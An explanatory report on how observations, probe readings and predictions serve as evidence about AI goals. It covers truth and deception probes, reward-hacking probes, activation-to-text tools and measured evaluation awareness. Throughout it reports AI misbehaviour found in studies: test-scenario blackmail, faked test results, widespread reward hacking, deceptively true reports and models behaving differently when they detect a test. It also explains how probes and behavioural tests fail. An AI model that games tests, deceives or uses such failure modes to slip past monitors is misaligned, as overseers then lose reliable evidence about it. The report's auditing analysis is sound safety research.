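# Observed internal states and predicted behaviour as evidence about AI systems

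## Four kinds of claim: observed or predicted, internal or external

Debates about AI risk draw on observations of what AI systems have done and what researchers have measured inside them, and on predictions of what such systems will do later, when they are more capable or when people use them in new settings. The two are easy to confuse because people describe both in terms of wanting, believing and intending. A remark that a model "wants to avoid shutdown" may be a summary of a test result or a guess about future behaviour.

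Both sides of the debate confuse these kinds of claim. Sceptics complain that nobody has observed an AI wanting to do harm, only predicted it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a version of this complaint against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AIs built by anything like current methods would acquire alien preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone. The paper objects that the book's case consists of parables and an analogy to evolution, with almost no experimental work on existing models. It adds that millions of people use these systems every day, often in situations that never appeared in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting. It compares suspecting hidden malice anyway to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work of planning to poison the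 office.

The other side complains that an AI's good behaviour so far tells you nothing about what it wants, though Yudkowsky and Soares's own wording is milder. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that a model's insistence on its own friendliness is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", since its developers trained it until it said that sort of thing. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, adds that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice.

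Claims about AI systems differ in two separate ways. A claim may concern something that has already happened and left a record, or something that has yet to happen. It may also concern what goes on inside a system, or what the system does and causes. Barnett and colleagues contrast an external observation (everyday good conduct) with an internal prediction (the preferences of future AIs), which makes being external and being observed look like the same advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares treat behaviour as evidence, but a reader can easily miss this because they discount an external observation as a guide to something internal. On the same page, they list recorded misbehaviour, from blackmail in test scenarios to faked results on coding tasks, in support of their theory that AIs have "alien drives".

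Kept apart, the two distinctions give four combinations.

| | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | During a test last week, a measurement associated with deception ran high inside the model | The next version of the model will more often represent that it is being tested |
| External | The model faked a test result last week | The model will fake results for paying customers next month |

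External, observed claims are behavioural observations. Yudkowsky and Soares cite one from Anthropic, which noticed that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed coding tests by returning the exact values the tests expected, without solving the general problem. A dull conversation in which a model answers politely and correctly is also a behavioural observation, although people in these debates tend to use "evidence" to mean either a scandal or a laboratory result. A year of good conduct is evidence of this kind, but the claim that it will continue is a prediction.

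Internal observations come from instruments. While training its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tracked "features", patterns in the model's internal numbers that researchers had matched to concepts such as deception or unsafe behaviour. Staff sampled transcripts at intervals, took the highest value that each feature reached in each transcript, and flagged transcripts with values in the top one percent relative to a comparison set. An automated pipeline then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where a feature had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model reading a text about deception or writing a fictional character who deceives. This sorting was needed because the instrument gave staff only a number, which did not show why the feature had fired. Here, a "reading" means the output of any such instrument, or any report meant to show what is going on inside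 a model.

An internal-state claim is a further kind of claim, which says that a model has a certain belief, goal or intention. People have to infer it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that its analyses indicate that a later model, Mythos 5, is aware, while taking reckless actions for a user, that those actions are transgressive. Strictly, such a claim doesn't fit in any square of the table, because it concerns the present rather than the future and nobody observes the awareness directly. People infer internal-state claims from claims in the left-hand column, then use them to support claims in the right-hand column.

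Predictions about internals are common in the literature on superintelligence, and the most ambitious is Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis about the preferences of mature AIs. A more modest prediction about internals is that the next model will show more evaluation awareness, meaning that it will more often represent that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. External predictions concern what a model may do or cause after release. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) contains both an observation and a prediction within a few lines. The observation is that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties in evaluations that Anthropic ran before release. The prediction is Anthropic's judgement that an already released model, Claude Fable 5, poses "very low alignment risk", since risk concerns what has not happened yet.

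### An audit before release

One invented case will serve from here on. Auditors examine a language model before its developer releases it, and three letters stand for what they care about:

- S is the claim that the model has a standing goal of hiding its failures from users.
- R is a reading: a probe flags this goal during the audit.
- O is an outcome: a serious hidden failure in the first month of use.

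A language model processes text in small pieces, and for each piece every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Activations change with the input, unlike the weights, which are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for some property. Researchers fit it on examples where they already know whether the property is present, then run it on cases where they don't. (How probes work, and the ways they go wrong, is the subject of the next section.)

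A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Auditors can read it, but *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that they will miss any reasoning that does not appear in the text. A chain of thought can fit in two places in the table. The fact that the model wrote those words is a behavioural observation, but the words become a reading when an auditor uses them as a guide to what happened inside the model.

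In this report, a mental state is a state that functions as a belief, goal or intention. To say that the model has the goal in S is to say that something in it steers its behaviour towards hiding failures from users, across many situations and by whatever means are available. S can be true or false whether or not the model has conscious experience. Similarly, the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes "generalized" versions of belief and desire, broad enough that a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70, partly to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. A later section discusses the harder question of what a state must do to count as a belief or a goal.

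Two of Chalmers's distinctions matter for the audit. The first is between beliefs and goals. A model that represents "users don't know about this failure" may have that as a goal, or may only believe it, perhaps intending to tell them. The second is between attitudes active at a given moment, which in a neural network would lie in the activations, and standing attitudes, which would lie in the weights. S is a standing goal, so a probe on activations can detect it only while it is active. If the probe detects nothing, that may be because the model had no failure to hide during the audit.

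### How strongly an observation supports a claim

Suppose the probe does flag the model. How far should that move the auditors towards S? It depends on how much more probable the flag is if S is true than if S is false. This quantity is the likelihood ratio (or Bayes factor), and Bayes' rule says what to do with it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so that 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9:

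odds of S after seeing R = odds of S before × P(R if S is true) / P(R if S is false)

Suppose the auditors start with a 10 percent probability that the model has the goal, and the probe flags 80 percent of models that have it and 10 percent of models that don't. If the probe flags the model, the likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, which raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 percent. Counting models gives the same answer. Among 1,000 models, 100 have the goal and the probe flags 80 of them; 900 lack it and the probe flags 90 of those. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 have the goal. The probe seems fairly accurate, but the probability is still just under half because models without the goal are nine times as common. The absence of a flag would also be evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 20/90, which lowers the probability from 10 percent to a little over 2 percent.

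An observation with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid it is. The 80 percent is hard to estimate because doing so requires models known to have the goal. Researchers can partly address this by deliberately building models with hidden behaviours and testing auditing techniques on them, as in the test suite *AuditBench* (2026). This approach also assumes that a planted goal looks the same from the inside as one that arose by itself.

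Developers can also use the rule in reverse, starting with the confidence they want and working out the evidence they would need. In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Buck Shlegeris does this for scheming, which means intentionally working to subvert the developer's safety measures. His example developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is scheming, and wants a procedure that blocks 95 percent of schemers and only 10 percent of other models. A non-schemer must then be about 20 times as likely to pass as a schemer. A test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time supplies a factor of 9, so a pass would lower the 20 percent to just under 3. Shlegeris doubts that a search for bad behaviour before release would do even that well. He thinks it might yield a factor of 2, which would leave the developer at 11 percent.

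The two complaints concern different quantities, the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. A poisoner would bring cookies just as a generous colleague would, so the cookies have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Nobody worries about them because very few colleagues are poisoners. The two camps dispute whether unwelcome goals are similarly rare among AIs, and the analogy assumes that they are. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about trained friendliness concerns the likelihood ratio. If training makes a model talk in a friendly way whatever its goals, friendly talk is weak evidence about what those goals are. Barnett and colleagues have a better argument than the cookies in the variety of the record. A model with strange goals would have had many chances to reveal them, in situations its training never covered. That should push the ratio away from 1, though by less than the number of conversations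 suggests, because the same training shaped all of them and they are far from independent tests.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains when test results cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about what a model is disposed to do. If both hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible result of a finite set of tests, then every result has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, however carefully the tests are scored. Evaluation awareness can cause this, because a model that detects cues of being tested can comply when they are present and do something else when they are absent. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, so that it complied perfectly when the prompt carried an explicit sign of evaluation and diverged when the prompt conveyed the same thing implicitly. Because this behaviour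 was trained in deliberately, the experiment doesn't indicate how often ordinary training would produce it.

He also says explicitly that behavioural tests remain informative. They find real failures, and a pass counts against every hypothesis on which the model would probably have failed, so it is good evidence that the model is not careless or openly badly behaved. "Tells you nothing" is therefore right only about the comparison between a well-meaning model and one that imitates it perfectly under test.

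### Forecasts and how to score them

The auditors' employer probably cares less about S than about O. A forecast is a probability that somebody assigns to an outcome, and S helps to produce one. Suppose a serious hidden failure turns up in the first month for half of the models that have the goal and for 5 percent of those that lack it, since software can also fail unnoticed without any such goal. Before the audit, the probability of O was 9.5 percent. The flag raises the probability of S to 47 percent and that of O to about 26 percent, provided the flag is evidence about O only through S.

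At the end of the month, we can check the forecast against whether O happened. If O is a hidden failure, somebody has to go through the logs, and a failure that nobody finds will be counted as no failure. Even a correctly recorded result is little evidence of whether the forecast was good, because a forecast of 26 percent is compatible with either outcome. A single result can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent.

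People can judge forecasts as a series. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the outcomes to which they gave 26 percent, about 26 percent occur, and likewise at other levels. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If about 9.5 percent of models misbehave, somebody who gives 9.5 percent to every model will be calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide which model to hold back.

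The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 26 percent forecast scores about 0.55 if the failure happens and 0.07 if it doesn't, while a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. When the outcome is rare, a useful instrument may improve the score only slightly. With the numbers above, a forecaster who ignores the probe and always says 9.5 percent would average about 0.086, and one who uses it correctly would average about 0.080.

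All this requires many similar cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his figure by redoing the sums. The essay contrasts it with "P(doom)", the probability that AI puts an end to humanity, for which there are no such records. First-month failures are closer to Graunt's case, since developers release many models and the outcome for each is known once the month ends.

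Once the month is over, the auditors will know whether O occurred and can use that as evidence about S, like any other behavioural observation. On the figures above, a failure is ten times as probable if the model has the goal, so finding one would raise their probability for S from 47 percent to about 90. Until then they have only the predicted 26 percent probability of a failure, which they cannot use to raise the 47 percent because they calculated it from that figure.

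## Readings taken from a model's activations

So far this report has described the auditors' probe only by its two error rates. Building a probe takes labelled examples, access to the model's activations and very little computing. The best-documented probes are built to detect whether a statement is true, partly because anybody can check the labels, so they are the clearest examples of how the method works and where it has gone wrong.

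### Fitting a linear probe

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) gave the language model LLaMA3-8B sentences they knew to be true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true) and "Indium has the symbol As" (false). For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the model's twelfth layer at the last token, or piece of text. They chose the last token because experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had shown that language models encode information about a statement's truth there. They chose the twelfth layer because the activations for true and false sentences were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group. Each sentence was represented by a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

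A linear probe is a direction in that space plus a cut-off. The simplest way to find the direction is to average the points for the true sentences, average the points for the false ones, and subtract:

w = (mean of true sentences) − (mean of false sentences)

A new sentence with activations a gets the score w·a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆, which measures how far its point lies along the direction. Scores above the cut-off count as "true" and the rest as "false". Other fitting methods, such as logistic regression, set the weights differently, but the score is still a weighted sum of the activations.

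In the audit, a score above the cut-off is a flag, so the cut-off determines both error rates. If the auditors lower it, they catch more models that have the goal but also flag more that don't. Researchers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but the auditors have to act on a particular flag, and a flag's likelihood ratio depends on the cut-off.

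The error rates are informative only on examples that were not used in the fitting. With 4,096 weights to adjust, a fit can perfectly separate a few hundred examples even if their labels are random. Deciding how much the new examples should differ from the old ones is the hard part.

### Present in the activations, or used by the model

If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain enough information to recover the labels, at least for sentences of that sort. The information may be there without the model using it, just as a voice recording contains information about the room even if nobody listens for it.

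It is also unclear which property the probe has found. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that concepts such as "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" might have mostly the same labels as truth in a typical dataset. A probe for any of them would then score about as well as a probe for truth.

To test whether a model uses the direction w, researchers can add a multiple of w to its activations while it processes a sentence, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output changes as expected. Friedman and Duede cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which such interventions made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. As a control, researchers can add a vector of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance may change what a model writes.

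If pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction w changes the model's answer, that is much better evidence that the model uses w than the probe's accuracy is. But the push can produce activations that no ordinary input would, so the changed answer shows that later layers respond to w, and doesn't quite show that they relied on it before the intervention. Deleting the component along w tests reliance more directly, but if the answer stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

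To test for a goal of hiding failures, the auditors would want to see the model conceal more when they push along the probe's direction and own up more when they remove it. (Whether a state that passes such tests deserves the name of a goal is the next section's subject.)

### The negation failure and its repair

Early work on truth probes shows how a good test score can mislead. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, from cities to chemical elements. Their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, was more flexible than a single direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning topic-specific facts. On average it classified 71 to 83 percent of statements correctly, depending on the language model. Asking one of the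 models directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was barely more accurate than chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similarly good results. They then negated the sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun", labelled true, became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", labelled false. The probes' accuracy on scientific facts fell from about 81 to 83 percent to between 37 and 41 percent. Across two topics and three layers, five of the six probes were less accurate than chance. Adding the original, unnegated facts to the training data, along with negated statements about another topic, raised accuracy only to between 53 and 63 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but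 not elsewhere.

Accuracy well below 50 percent is odd, because a probe that had merely lost the signal would score about 50. Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation. They model the activations of a sentence as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true from false, but its sign reverses when the sentence contains "not".

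The activations of true and false affirmative sentences differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe fitted only on those sentences finds the direction t_G + t_P. For negated sentences the difference is 2(t_G − t_P), and its component along the probe's direction is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If the two vectors are equally long, the probe is at chance on negated sentences, and if t_P is longer, it labels them backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were small networks on a different model, so the formula can't reproduce their numbers, but it shows how a probe can score below chance.

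The problem can be fixed by fitting on both kinds of sentence and keeping only t_G. With that direction, Bürger and colleagues separated true from false for both affirmative and negated sentences, with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on sentences joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which they had used in fitting. Their full classifier was 94 percent accurate, both on factual statements and on lies that models produced in more realistic scenarios. They found the same two-dimensional pattern in several model families. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that generalisation may instead depend more on the model than on the probe. If so, we cannot assume that either the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported or this fix will carry over to other models.

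So the negation failure is history, but the kind of mistake behind it is not. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a team that again included Bürger, tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception. They built three sets of examples in which truth runs against something that normally accompanies it:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes a false answer the more probable continuation.
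- Persona belief: the model plays somebody who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the correct answer arrives in round ones while the wrong answer obeys the instruction.

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Many also failed on a larger set of 8,916 responses, half of them from models playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who deny established facts. The failures were worst when the true and the false answer both appeared under the character's prompt, so that a probe could no longer succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues then built a new linear probe that passes all three tests. This is progress, but they designed the probe knowing which confounders it had to handle, and nobody has shown that these are the only three.

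Auditors would also miss some deception even with a perfect truth probe. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, if a model skips a failing test and reports that every test it ran has passed, it is hiding a failure, but a truth probe would not flag the report because it is true.

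### Probes for reward hacking

Researchers can also use probes to look for conduct such as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure that training or a test rewards without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the answer key. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals, covers three of the most capable open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The company found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts on three common benchmarks for AI agents. The reported behaviour ranged from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem afresh.

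The researchers found their direction by the subtraction described above, using simple synthetic examples of code. Goodfire reports that the resulting probes work well beyond the data its staff fitted them on, and catch cases that a second language model misses when it reads the chain of thought. The probes also need little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway.

To check that the direction didn't just reflect a quirk of the synthetic code, Goodfire looked at which passages of internet text scored highest along it. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be very fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another described an image-translation system that hid information it would need later in a nearly imperceptible signal. Neither resembles the training examples on the surface, which is good evidence that the direction tracks a broad concept of gaming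 a measure. But a model reading about computer manufacturers isn't cheating, so a high score there is the kind of false alarm that Anthropic's automated pipeline had to discard when a deception feature fired on a story about a deceiver. Goodfire's title says that models "know", but the passages support the weaker claim that these models represent the concept and that the representation is active when they cheat.

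The usefulness of a reading also depends on what auditors can already see. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, trained a very small model on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the reward checker. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as string matching. However, the model had learned only crude tricks, and the argument for using probes is that they might catch tricks that can't be detected from the output.

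### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question that somebody thought of beforehand. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool with no such limit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two further language models around the one under study. The verbaliser takes a single activation vector h and produces a few short paragraphs of text. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

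‖h − ĥ‖²

so the pair does well when the text carries enough information to rebuild the original numbers.

Both models begin as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt with a slot into which the software inserts h, as if it were a word. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the reconstructor's internal state is that of a network that has just read a description inside a prompt, so a final fitted transformation converts that state into an estimate of h. Plain copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then train the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with rewards for low reconstruction error, and the reconstructor by ordinary regression.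 The finished pairs recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations; always guessing the average would recover 0 percent.

The formula does not measure the meaning of the text. The error would be just as low if the two models came to use a private code in which "carrot" stood for suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and in early runs without the summaries, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The starting point and a penalty for straying from it keep the text readable.

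Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French does little harm to reconstruction, which rules out most codes that depend on exact wording. But a text can support accurate reconstruction and still be false, because a false statement used consistently as a signal would survive translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports something similar in an artificial setting where the right answers are known. Jointly trained pairs regularly came to depend on false wording. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related distinction between identifying an activation and describing it, since a text can do the first without the second. It cites an independently developed system whose texts could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, although simple linear probes were better at classifying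 the same activations.

Readers can catch some of the verbaliser's errors by comparing its text with the input. Given the opening line of a rhyme about a carrot, it produced a quotation about "my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones, so the researchers advise giving more weight to themes and recurring claims. They could check only claims about the input, and there is no comparable way to check a claim about the model's suspicions.

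Interventions can also help test these readings. In the rhyme, the text produced from the activations at the end of the first line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already preparing to end the next line on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in that text to a mouse (and the carrots to cheese), ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations at that point. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time.

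Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", steering might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and when a user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and steered with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

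### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the transcript the paper presents, the model declined to do so and wrote nothing about being tested. The verbaliser's text for one of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

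The verbaliser can invent quotations, so one striking sentence from it would be weak evidence. The team instead measured how often evaluation awareness appeared across many outputs. For each transcript, they drew 50 random tokens from the model's responses, ran the verbaliser on each, and had another model judge whether any of the 50 texts expressed awareness of an evaluation. Human graders agreed with that judge on 97 percent of a sample of 186 texts. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 it never mentioned being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, the rate was 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent on ordinary conversations from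 users who had let the company train on their data.

There is no answer key for what the model represented. The team instead varied things that ought to change it, and checked whether the measurement followed:

1. They compared evaluations with real use. The measurement was generally higher on the evaluations.
2. They added a vector to the model's activations, derived separately by contrasting a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations where they tried both directions, pushing towards awareness raised the measurement and pushing away lowered it.
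3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measurement fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

The comparison with real use and the rewriting would have given the same results even if the verbaliser were responding to the input's resemblance to an exam question and the model had drawn no conclusion from it. The steering is stronger evidence because it leaves the prompt unchanged, but it doesn't settle whether the activations represent "I am being tested" or only the topic of testing. Two of the 50 internal coding sessions used as controls were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

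The percentages also depend on how many texts are drawn, so they are not probabilities. If any of 50 texts is enough for a flag, drawing 100 would raise the figure without any change in the model. On the blackmail test, the measurement was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measurement to compare tests and conditions. Such comparisons support their conclusion that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented being tested without saying so. The section on forecasts covers how this affects the value of a test.

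### From a flag to a probability

In the first section, the auditors began with a 10 percent probability that the model had the goal. As an invented example, suppose instead that only one model in 1,000 has the goal, and that a much better probe flags 95 percent of the models that have it and 1 percent of the rest.

Among 100,000 models, 100 would have the goal, and the probe would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 models without the goal. A flagged model therefore has the goal with probability 95 / (95 + 999), or about 8.7 percent. The flag multiplies the odds by 95, but they start at only 1 to 999. For a flagged model to have even odds of having the goal, the auditors would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,050.

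The same probe would look very accurate on Goodfire's benchmarks, where half of all attempts involve reward hacking. There, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 95 means a 99 percent probability of reward hacking. So knowing that a probe is usually right when it fires is little help in predicting how it will do where the target is a hundred times rarer.

The effect of a 1 percent false-alarm rate also depends on what is being counted. If the rate applies to each transcript, and the auditors run 100 unrelated transcripts from an innocent model, the chance of at least one false flag is 63 percent. Goodfire mentions that a recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts. If nearly all were innocent, a 1 percent rate would leave somebody nearly five million false flags to check. Even at that scale, flags help auditors decide where to look first.

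When auditors search a model for a hidden goal, finding nothing may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a concealed motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and set AI agents to find the motive. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agents succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 percent with its other tools. That is a large improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time.

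### Two readings of the same activations

After a flag has brought them to 8.7 percent, the auditors will naturally want a second opinion. Suppose they fit another probe to the same activations, with the same error rates, and it flags the model as well. Multiplying by 95 again would give about 90 percent. That step is correct only if the two probes err independently. In general,

P(R₁ and R₂ if S) / P(R₁ and R₂ if not S) = [P(R₁ if S) / P(R₁ if not S)] × [P(R₂ if S and R₁) / P(R₂ if not S and R₁)]

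The last factor is how many times more often the second probe fires on models with the goal than on models without it, counting only models that the first probe has already flagged. The 1 percent false-alarm rate can't be used here because it is an average over all models without the goal, and the ones already flagged are the most likely to cause another false alarm.

| Second probe, on models the first has flagged | Its likelihood ratio | Probability of S after both flags |
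|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the first probe's | 95 | about 90% |
| Flags 98% of those with the goal and half of the rest | about 2 | about 16% |
| Flags exactly the same models | 1 | 8.7% |

The top row is the least realistic. Two probes fitted on similar examples and applied to the same activations will tend to pick up the same confounders. If one scores compliance with instructions as honesty, the other probably will too. The eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested differed mainly in their training data. A verbaliser run on the same layer differs more from a probe than a second probe does, but its input includes the same misleading activations. The 50 texts from one transcript are also far from being 50 separate tests.

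Better corroboration comes from a source that could not have made the same mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, at points where nothing obvious in the prompt suggested it, as though the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples with this fault.

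## When an internal representation counts as a belief, a goal or an intention

Suppose the auditors' probe passes every check described in the last section. It works on new examples, and steering along its direction changes how much the model conceals. The auditors are confident that a pattern in the activations represents "users don't know about this failure", but they don't yet know whether the model believes this, wants it to be true, or is only considering it.

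### From an active concept to an attitude

Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Auditors therefore need to know how the concepts combine into a proposition, which is what a whole sentence expresses. They also need to know the model's attitude to that proposition, for example whether the model believes it, has it as a goal, gives it some probability or supposes it for the sake of argument.

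Most instruments identify concepts rather than whole propositions. Chalmers discusses Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which used a sparse auto-encoder, a network that represents a model's activations using a few active features out of as many as 34 million. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly. Another was active when the model was sycophantic. But people can flatter without thinking about flattery, so that feature may mark a habit of the model rather than a concept it is using. Feng and colleagues have decoded whole propositions, such as "Greg lives in Italy", in small artificial settings, by training one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country. Chalmers doubts that either method extends easily to attitudes.

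It is harder to tell whether a state is a belief, a goal or an intention than to tell what it represents, because the answer depends on what the state does across many situations, including what would change it and what it would lead the model to do. A reading records only one situation. It can be strong evidence that the model represents p, but the model must represent p both to believe it and to suppose it, so the reading may be about equally likely in either case.

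### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein had shown that early truth probes failed on negated sentences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four conditions that a representation must meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They argue that testing for any one in isolation can mislead.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes Othello-GPT, a very simple model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello (F5, D6, C3 and so on). The lists included neither the rules nor a description of the board, but the model learned to produce mostly legal moves. To apply the conditions to this model, we can ask whether it believes, at some point in a game, that there is a black tile on e4.

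Accuracy requires the representation to be true when we would expect the system to have true beliefs. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. But the results depend on how researchers describe the board. Friedman and Duede note that later work got very different results when it labelled squares relative to the player whose turn it was. The model may not divide up the board the way we do when we say "There is a black tile on e4".

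Coherent beliefs fit together. A system that believes p, for example, should disbelieve not-p. The Othello probes can't show a contradiction about a single square, because each must choose one of three answers. A better test is whether the answers for all the squares fit together as one board. The evidence on this is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that models can do well on the usual tests while their internal models vary in coherence. They also cite a study that traced some of Othello-GPT's success to a collection of rules of thumb.

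Uniformity means that the model uses the same kind of representation in every domain. Othello-GPT has only one domain, so the condition barely applies. Every game begins with one of four moves, and in the closest thing to a test, Li and colleagues removed all the games that began with one of them from the training data. The model played those games just as well. For a language model, uniformity would mean that the direction separating true from false statements about cities also separates them for chemistry, as Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction appears to do.

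A system uses a representation only if the representation guides what the system does. A probe that can read the Othello board from a model's activations doesn't establish this. The activations might only preserve the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board from that list. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations so that the probe would read a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when those moves were illegal on the real one.

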